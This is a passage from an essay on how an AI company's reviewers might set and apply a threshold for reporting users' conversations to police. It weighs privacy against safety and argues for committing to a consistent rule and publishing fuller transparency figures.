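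| Judgment: find the sufficient reason | Reviewers decide whether the risk justifies a report | A rule with reasons behind it, but some uncertainty about its limits | There may be no answer to find |
| Judgment: commit to one side | Reviewers follow the side the company or legislature has taken | The commitment, while it lasts | Whoever commits needs authority over both people |

A company doesn't have to treat every stage of the choice the same way. It can first judge which versions of the rule users or possible victims could clearly reject, such as reporting every violent sentence or never reporting anyone. If it tossed a coin before doing this, it could select an unacceptable rule. Several versions with slightly different thresholds will probably remain, and the company may find no further reason to prefer one. It then has to commit, and it is better to commit to a rule than to pick a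 side in each conversation, because people can rely on a rule only if reviewers apply it consistently.

The reviewers who read the waiter's messages on Monday would then only have to decide whether the messages meet the threshold, not how privacy compares with safety in general. Some conversations will be borderline, and for those a reviewer has to make a judgment promptly and record her reasons. Flipping a coin is most defensible at this last stage, if two reviewers still disagree and delay would make things worse. Even then, the company would have to explain why it did not ask a third reviewer.

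Such a rule can reassure people only if the company makes enough public. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin. If the report gave only the number of referrals, the waiter would learn very little about what he can expect. He would also need to know how many conversations the reviewers read and how often the police found no danger. The manager would want to know how many attacks came from users the reviewers had decided not to report.
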